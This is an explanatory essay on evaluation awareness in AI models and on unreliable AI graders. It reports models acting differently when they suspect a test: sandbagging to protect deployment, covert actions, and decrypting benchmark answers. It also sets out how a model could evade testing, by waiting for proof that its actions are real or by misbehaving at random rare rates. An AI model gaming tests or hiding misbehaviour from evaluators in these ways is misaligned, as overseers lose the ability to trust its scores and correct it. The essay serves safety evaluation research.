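With a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would pass nearly all tests and still be free to misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. This would be true even if only one conversation in 1,000 were a test, in which case about 98% of the conversations the detector flagged would be real.

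A model can recognise a test without saying so, so counting mentions in its written output can miss cases. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activations. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a version of SWE-Bench and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from real ones. The probes classed existing deception tests as test-like, so these tests may look artificial to the model too.

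Some of this reasoning arises during training unrelated to safety. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a stage in the training of o3, an older OpenAI model. This stage rewarded o3 for solving difficult tasks and included no alignment exercises. Over that period, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 reasoned explicitly about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

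The rate also depends on what the model stands to gain. In one exercise, the researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. As training went on, o3 referred to the evaluation more often. There was no such rise when they told it that a low score would block release, although they had again told it that it was being evaluated. Such a rate therefore partly reflects whether the test matters to the task, not just whether the model has recognised it.

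### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

Comparing models that metagame more or less can mislead about whether metagaming makes them behave worse. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in a test about falsifying records fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the exercise where a high score would block release, both rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. However, o3 went through safety training during that period, which could have changed both metagaming and misbehaviour. The same confounding arises when comparing patients whose doctors chose their treatment.

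OpenAI and Apollo Research edited a model's reasoning to examine how recognising a test affects its behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's head, describes the experiments in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from runs that contained it, covert behaviour increased. They also inserted such reasoning, which the same model had written elsewhere, into runs that lacked it, and covert behaviour decreased. Hobbhahn says the changes were statistically clear, though recognition did not account for all of the model's good behaviour.

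These experiments are much better evidence about cause than the rates in the table, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. They show that this model looked more honest in the tests than it would have if it had not reasoned about being tested, but they do not establish how it behaves with real users. Removing a sentence from the chain of thought may leave the model's recognition of the test intact in its activations, and Vishwarupe and colleagues note that a test with the reasoning removed still differs from real use in many other ways.

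The finding matters for judging OpenAI's attempt to train covert behaviour out of its models. According to Hobbhahn, this training at least doubled how often the model reasoned about being tested, even though the researchers had removed examples of such reasoning from the training data. Some of the improvement in test scores could therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the scores alone can't show the training lastingly reduced covert behaviour outside the tests.

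Hobbhahn also describes a different intervention, which Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model ran, researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. The suppressed features may also have other functions, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of recognising a test.

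A much easier experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and the researcher calls it very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a similar note to a task that measures how far a model's own values bias its answers, and the bias shrank greatly. If the models had already silently recognised the test, the note should have made little difference, so recognition probably did not cause the bias measured without it.

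#### When tests make models look worse

Models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests for agents with how they behaved when facing similar decisions in real use. The tests are long tasks in which an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

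Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance, but telling them what it was testing raised performance substantially when the stated objective was correct and lowered it substantially when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong objective. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect in an ordinary job. The real decisions were comparable but not identical to the test tasks, so differences between the tasks could account for some of the gap, but not for the effect of changing the stated objective.

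*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a similar split in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities rather than a test of its limits. A single rate of "evaluation awareness" combines these two cases, though they have opposite effects on the result.

Making a test look more like real use can therefore improve a model's score. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote 371 role-playing prompts until a probe classed them as more like deployment, while trying to keep each task the same. Across the models tested, honesty rose by 12.6% and deception fell by 25.5%. Rewriting may also have changed how strongly the scenarios encouraged deception, so test recognition may not explain all of the improvement.

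Some models recognise a safety test and misbehave anyway. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research in its reasoning and called scenarios alignment honeypots (traps set to tempt a model), but still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to protect its deployment. Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score on a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them.

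### What recent system cards report

Developers now publish figures on test recognition for most major models, but a recognition rate alone does not show how far to adjust a test score. For example, the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. A score of 6 means that an AI investigator, using tools that read the model's activations, found signs that recognition had shaped a concrete choice.

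That is a stronger claim than a count of how often the model mentions a test, but it rests on an AI judge's reading of the activations, not an experiment. As cheema complains, the card gives little or no indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts and recognition influenced its choices in 43% of them. The true rate could be as high as 44% if the model would have misbehaved in every one of those 43% without recognising the test, or zero if recognition caused all the misbehaviour. Neither extreme is likely, but the published rate does not rule them out.

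Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, states that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it, adding a warning that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also advised readers to consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. One of those tests was a hacking task that included a hidden, illegitimate way to succeed. Astra never tried it, whereas Sol, an earlier model, tried it most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. That is a reason to doubt the result, but only an experiment like Apollo's could show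 whether Astra would have cheated without that reasoning.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the quantity that these reports leave out. For a task $x$ and some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, let $P_T(x)$ be how often the model shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and $P_D(x)$ how often it does so in contexts like real use. The Evaluation Differential is

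$$\text{ED}(x) = P_T(x) - P_D(x).$$

They prove that an average score can't identify the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request in tests and none in real use, while another refuses half in both. Over equal numbers of test-like and realistic contexts, both models refuse 50% of the time. The difference is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second, but extra runs wouldn't distinguish them unless someone scored the two kinds of context separately.

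Ordinary safety tests often contain only test-like contexts, which makes them less informative than the test in the proof. On such a test, the first model would score 100% and the second 50%. A company choosing between them on these scores would pick the first model, even though it refuses nothing in real use.

A safety claim can therefore fail even when the test result seems to leave a wide margin. In an invented example from the same paper, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the highest acceptable rate is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 points, the rate in real use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false. Some conclusions hold even when the differential is large. For instance, a model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of doing it, whatever the rate in real use.

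The differential is a form of conditional shift, and it is hard to turn into covariate shift by recording more variables. Evaluators may not know which cues the model uses to recognise a test. If every test prompt contains a cue, they also have no cue-free prompts to weight more heavily.

The formula also has the same form as a CATE, with the test context as the treatment. For many behaviours, evaluators can measure this effect directly by running the same tasks in both contexts, but not when running a task realistically would be dangerous.

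### Can a safe test look dangerous?

That exception leads to an argument that some recognition is unavoidable. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls the underlying problem the safe-to-dangerous shift. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before giving a model the power to do serious harm, evaluators want to know how it would use that power.
2. The test has to be safe, so it must prevent the harm, for instance by using a fake bank account or a sealed-off network.
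3. A useful deployment gives the model some real power, and so some ability to do harm.
4. The test therefore always differs from deployment in whether the model's actions have real consequences.
5. A capable enough model could find evidence of that difference, for example by checking whether a payment had arrived.
6. A model with harmful aims could behave well until it had such evidence, and then stop.

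If all six premises hold, passing every safe test does not rule out serious harm later. Evaluators also can't directly measure how well a new model distinguishes tests from deployment, because they would have to deploy it before they knew it was safe.

The argument is about agents that cause harm through their actions, such as deleting data or moving money. Its fourth premise does not apply to harms such as a hateful reply, which is the same text whether or not a user ever reads it. Evaluators can therefore safely generate one from a real user's message, which is why replayed conversations look so much like real ones to GPT-5.2.

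Most practical work targets the fifth premise, since models have limited abilities and better tests are harder to recognise. Anthropic found that ten models showed evaluation awareness less often after it rewrote its test scenarios to be more plausible and added a classifier to check their realism. OpenAI's simulated tools produced endings to coding tasks that an AI judge could not tell from real ones, but the judge only compared finished transcripts and could not explore the environment. Hobbhahn worries that any such method might make recognition harder to see without making it less common.

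Under the bounding proposal, a skilled, trusted red team would take the model's place. With AI assistance, internet access and the ability to run programs, the team would explore both tests and real working environments and try to tell them apart. The researchers would then train a classifier on transcripts of these sessions and check it on kinds of test it had not seen. If neither the team nor the classifier could tell tests from real environments, a model of about the same ability probably couldn't either.

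This would be expensive, and it assumes the team is at least as good as the model at finding clues. Language models can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from, and a model might use what it infers to decide what to investigate next, which the classifier could not do. The proposal is meant for models up to about the level of human experts. Its creators do not expect it to work for far more capable models, and they say it could not rule out scheming by itself.

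The experiments described here show that reasoning about a test can change what a model does during the test, which could happen without any longer plan. None of them shows a model pursuing a harmful aim consistently across many conversations, as the sixth premise requires.

*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* (2026) argues that such a plan would not require the model to recognise tests. A model that misbehaved whenever it failed to notice a test would soon get caught, because it would miss some tests. One that misbehaved only when certain that a situation was real could pass every test and still misbehave in deployment, even if it was certain in just 1% of high-stakes situations. More realistic tests would not stop it unless evaluators could also fake the details that convince it a situation is real.

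A commenter who worked on OpenAI's metagaming post objects that testing versus deployment may be the wrong distinction. A model might behave well only where it expects someone to monitor its actions, or where its behaviour could affect its future training. Showing that such a model can't tell tests from deployment would be falsely reassuring, because it could still misbehave wherever it thought nobody was checking.

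A model could also choose to misbehave at random in one conversation in 10,000. It would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave about 100 times in every million real conversations. It is hard to see how a current model could do this without revealing the plan in its reasoning. Evaluators could also simply run more tests, since about 30,000 representative ones would have a 95% chance of catching it. But more tests without real consequences would not catch a model that waits for proof that its actions are real.

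## Who evaluates, and what counts as the truth

Whoever scores a test can distort the result, as can a model that detects it is being tested. The table compares the cases by who ran the test, what they treated as the truth and what changed between the test and use. "Optimistic" means the model looked better in the test than it proved to be elsewhere.

| Case | What was predicted | Who judged it | What served as truth | What changed | Direction of error |
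|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin after stroke | Effect on death or dependency | Researchers reusing two trials | Outcomes in randomized groups | Patients, dose, follow-up | Optimistic on training patients only |
| Antipsychotics | Response or remission | Researchers reusing trial data | Clinicians' symptom ratings | Trial, age, stage of illness | Optimistic |
| Intensive blood-sugar control | Effect on deaths in subgroups | Researchers, some of whom had found the subgroups | Deaths in randomized groups | Patients, blood-sugar targets | Probably optimistic |
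| Oxygen for ventilated patients | Effect on deaths | The model's developers | Deaths in randomized groups | Country, oxygen ranges | No clear error, but imprecise |
| Choice of diabetes drug | Effect on blood sugar | The model's developers | Blood tests, adjusted for doctors' choices | From trials to ordinary practice | Trials understated the average benefit |
| Detectors of harmful requests | Whether a request is harmful | Outside researchers, Google | Labels on each dataset | Source, style and length of prompts | Optimistic |
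| ChatGPT's misbehaviour | Rate of bad replies | OpenAI | An AI grader's verdicts on real replies | Conversations, software | Hard prompts mostly pessimistic, worst forecast optimistic |
| Medical chatbots | Whether users name a relevant condition | University researchers | Doctors' agreed answers | Users had to describe the symptoms | Optimistic |
| Models that recognise a test | Rate of misbehaviour | Developers and outside testers | Verdicts on the model's actions, often by an AI grader | Cues that reveal a test | Both ways |

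### Outcomes and counterfactuals

In most of the medical cases, the outcome is easy to establish. Hospitals rarely misrecord a death, and a laboratory measures HbA1c the same way whichever drug a patient takes. The treatment effect is harder to establish because researchers see only one of each patient's two potential outcomes, and randomization makes up for this only when they compare groups.

People who evaluate AI models have the opposite problem. They can run the same prompt through an old model and a new one, or through one model with and without a safety instruction, as often as they like. But someone then has to decide whether each reply is harmful. People are too slow to read hundreds of thousands of replies, so another AI model usually does the grading.

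Some medical outcomes also depend on judgement, such as the symptom ratings in the antipsychotic trials, but randomization limits the damage. Suppose a rater detects a share $s$ of real events and wrongly records an event for a share $f$ of the patients who had none. If the true risk is $p$, the recorded risk is $s\,p + f\,(1-p)$. With true risks of $p_1$ in the treated arm and $p_0$ in the untreated arm, the recorded effect is

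$$(s-f)(p_1-p_0).$$

If $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%, a true reduction of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5 points. The errors make the effect look smaller, but they can't create or reverse an effect as long as $s$ and $f$ are the same in both arms and $s$ is larger than $f$.

A safety test usually reports a single rate rather than a difference between two rates, so the grader's false alarms do not cancel out. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies. A grader that catches 90% of these but flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will flag about 109 of the 100,000 replies, and about 100 of those will be harmless.

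Comparing two models on the same prompts removes the grader's error only if the grader makes the same mistakes about both. Drug trials can address this by blinding the rater, who then does not know which patients received the drug. Blinding an AI grader is only partly possible, because it has to read the text, and the style can reveal which model wrote it.

### Graders on unfamiliar text

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how much style matters. They took 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a story with the same meaning. Human labels for the stories agreed completely with the original labels, but the error rates of four AI graders changed:

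| Grader | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed, as stories | Harmless responses flagged, original | Flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The sample is small, and the increase in harms missed by the HarmBench grader comes from only 12 responses. But this kind of error could easily be mistaken for progress in safety. If 10% of a model's responses are harmful, these rates imply that the HarmBench grader would flag 28.6% of all responses written in the original style and 19.0% of those written as stories. A developer whose new model wrote in a more literary style would see the apparent rate of harm fall by a third, even if the true rate was still 10%.

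Smaller changes also affect graders' preferences. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that, for 9 of 11 graders, adding an apology to a response changed how often the grader preferred it by more than two percentage points.

A grader's accuracy can also depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the text. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problems, compared AI grades with human grades. Their correlation on whether an answer reached the right result was 0.76 for human-written answers and 0.62 for AI-written ones, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were few human reviewers. One grader, GPT-5.4-mini, passed a formal test for replacing a human reviewer on the human-written answers but failed it on the AI-written ones. An evaluator who had validated this grader only on human-written answers would have missed that failure.

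Some newer graders are less sensitive to wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the grading policy without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash's verdicts changed 7.6 percentage points more often after the rewording than on a repeat run of the same input. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such increase, although about 6% of its verdicts changed on repeat runs.

Good results on one benchmark are a poor guide to choosing a grader for another. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), graders' rankings shifted by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four graders on four benchmarks with small changes to format, wording and length. None of the graders was reliable throughout.

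Graders can also overstate harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared standard graders with human labels on more than 6,000 responses to harmful requests, many of which used jailbreaks, and found that the graders often did little better than chance. Many attacks seemed to succeed only because the grader had wrongly flagged a harmless response. The test was unusually hard, because people labelled only responses that another AI grader had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals.

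A grader's false alarms inflate measured success most for attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

A grader also has to apply the right definition of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 graders. Explaining recent slang and events to them raised their average F1 score, which falls with both missed harms and false alarms, by 0.06. But when the researchers changed the safety policy, the graders mostly kept applying the definition they had learned in training. A company with unusual rules could therefore get a failure rate that looks precise but measures compliance with different rules.

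### Blind spots that models share

A grader's mistakes are especially misleading when they match those of the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

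Suppose a grader that is right on 90% of questions uses its own answers to mark a model that is right on 70%. Both are right on 68% of the questions and both are wrong on 8%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the model's score will be

$$68\% + 0.6 \times 8\% = 72.8\%,$$

which is slightly too high. If the weaker model marks the stronger one instead, the score is still 72.8%, because it measures only how often the two agree. A model that is right 90% of the time would then look much worse than it is. Kim and colleagues found both patterns. Graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

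Using several graders helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten graders (five open models, each with two sets of instructions) choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206. By the same formula that applies to groups of similar test prompts, they were worth

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

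independent graders. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent graders. On a second dataset, which concerned safety, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Some of the shared errors may really be mistakes in the reference labels, since three graders that were all right would then all count as wrong.

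A grader that has the same weaknesses as the model it evaluates can hide the entire gap between the model's failure rates in a test and in real use. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of test replies and 6% of real ones. The grader catches 90% of the failures in the test, which are obvious, but only 30% of those in real use, which are subtler. Ignoring false alarms, it will flag 1.8% of replies in both settings, and the test will seem to have predicted real use perfectly.

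OpenAI's check of its forecasts used graders based on GPT-5 to judge both the simulated and the real replies, so a match between forecast and outcome shows that the simulation reproduced the graders' verdicts, whether or not those were right. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they acknowledge that their method depends on these graders. Detecting deception often requires reading the model's reasoning, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or leave out important steps.

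Both Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues recommend checking graders against a set of trusted labels. If people label a sample of outputs, they can estimate the grader's $s$ and $f$, and then recover the true rate $p$ from the flagged rate $q$:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

For example, if a grader flags 5% of replies, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, the true rate of bad replies is about 3.4%. But the labelled sample has to come from the setting of interest. In the example of the hidden gap, correcting both results with the error rate from the test would give 2% in each setting, and the gap would remain hidden. The check also takes more work when misbehaviour is rare, because people may have to read thousands of unflagged replies to find a few that the grader missed.

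### Who can check the result

Medical researchers can often check each other's work using the same data. The team that questioned the *Science* study of antipsychotics, for example, obtained the data from all five of its trials. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its forecasts this way, because the company holds the conversations and cannot simply publish users' private messages.

OpenAI therefore tested whether public conversations could serve as a substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models.

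The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance, but they would often mislead someone choosing between models.

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning. For misaligned behaviours, such as lying about tool use, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two more models and got 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. But for one behaviour, concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled without the reasoning.

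WildChat was a much poorer guide to what models do when they work as agents. In the six categories most closely related to such work, including false claims to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

An outside evaluator could run the same test on any company's model but would not know how far to trust the result. OpenAI could calculate these errors only because it had private data to compare against. The test may also work better on OpenAI's models than on other companies' models, because WildChat's users were talking to earlier OpenAI models.

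Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the grader. They acknowledge that it may have favored other OpenAI models. A second grader gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it could share the bias. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's testing tool, Petri, which ranked the 11 models common to both comparisons in almost the same order. However, both methods may mainly reflect the models' general quality rather than the rare, serious failures that Petri was designed to find.

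### Incentives

The limits on outside access matter more because developers have a stake in the results. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Many of the harms that testing could prevent also fall on people other than the company and its customers.

Drug companies have similar reasons to hurry, but a regulator can make approval depend on an external test. The US Food and Drug Administration required a second trial of 17OHP-C, the injection meant to prevent preterm births, and eventually withdrew approval after that trial found no benefit. Treatment-effect models often face a weaker check. The researchers who built the oxygen and diabetes models also validated them, and a successful validation is easier to publish than a failed one.

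Outside researchers who study AI safety may have the opposite incentive. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that striking demonstrations of dangerous behaviour attract more attention than null results. Researchers who invent a jailbreak also benefit if a grader wrongly marks harmless responses as harmful, because the jailbreak then looks more effective.

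A conflict of interest does not make a result wrong. OpenAI registered its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, then reported the unflattering result that they were no better overall than assuming no change. But readers still have to take the underlying measurements on trust.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. They give three main reasons for it:

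- Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. For instance, a model may answer multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts.
- Benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.
- Testers cannot foresee every failure. Putting a harmful request in the past tense, for example, can get around a model's safety training.

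The gap in AI safety evaluations is broader than the loss of accuracy when a treatment-effect model moves to a new trial. A benchmark that rewards shortcuts would be misleading even if the users and the environment stayed the same. Models also sometimes do worse in tests than they could, so a test can understate their abilities as well as overstate them. Bengio and colleagues treat developers' control of information as a separate problem, but it also makes the gap harder for outsiders to measure.

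### What reformers propose

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to prepare a "Validity Case" before they rely on an AI system for important decisions about people. This document would state exactly what the institution claims the system can do, for whom and in what setting, with evidence for each part. For example, if a hospital had good evidence that a chatbot drafts useful messages for doctors to check, it could not use that evidence to justify letting the chatbot advise patients alone.

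The document would also list changes that require new tests, such as an updated model or a different group of patients, and name someone with the power to suspend the system. Independent assessors would review the evidence if mistakes could have severe consequences.

Even a randomized trial showing that AI-written summaries save doctors time would not show that the summaries preserve the meaning of the medical record. If doctors corrected the AI's mistakes during the trial, it would measure the benefit of doctors and AI working together. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal still needs testing.

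In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to examine run logs, which record an agent's instructions, actions and results during a test. They examined logs from τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some of these tasks, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow.

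Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average chance that an agent would complete a task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of this increase may come from the search for errors, which started with tasks that almost every agent failed, though the flawed tasks were also checked by hand. The original scores therefore probably understated the agents' abilities. They also concealed a difference in reliability between two models with similar scores. Persistent simulated customers persuaded one of them to break the airline's policy about four times as often as the other.

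Reading thousands of logs requires AI graders, which can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a specified behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and they recommend checking the graders against human labels on held-out logs. They suggest protecting trade secrets and private data by removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

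Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies compare newer public datasets, collected with users' consent, with their own data and report how well the two agree. Outside evaluators would then know which behaviours the public data can predict, without companies having to release private conversations.

Checks after release are the nearest equivalent to testing a treatment-effect model in a new hospital. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control over AI, including deception and self-replication. By their partly subjective ratings, none of the studies had high external validity. They call for more realistic tests, independent evaluators, and monitoring and incident reports after release. For the most dangerous abilities, however, a realistic test might be too dangerous to run, and a failure might be irreversible by the time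 monitoring revealed it.
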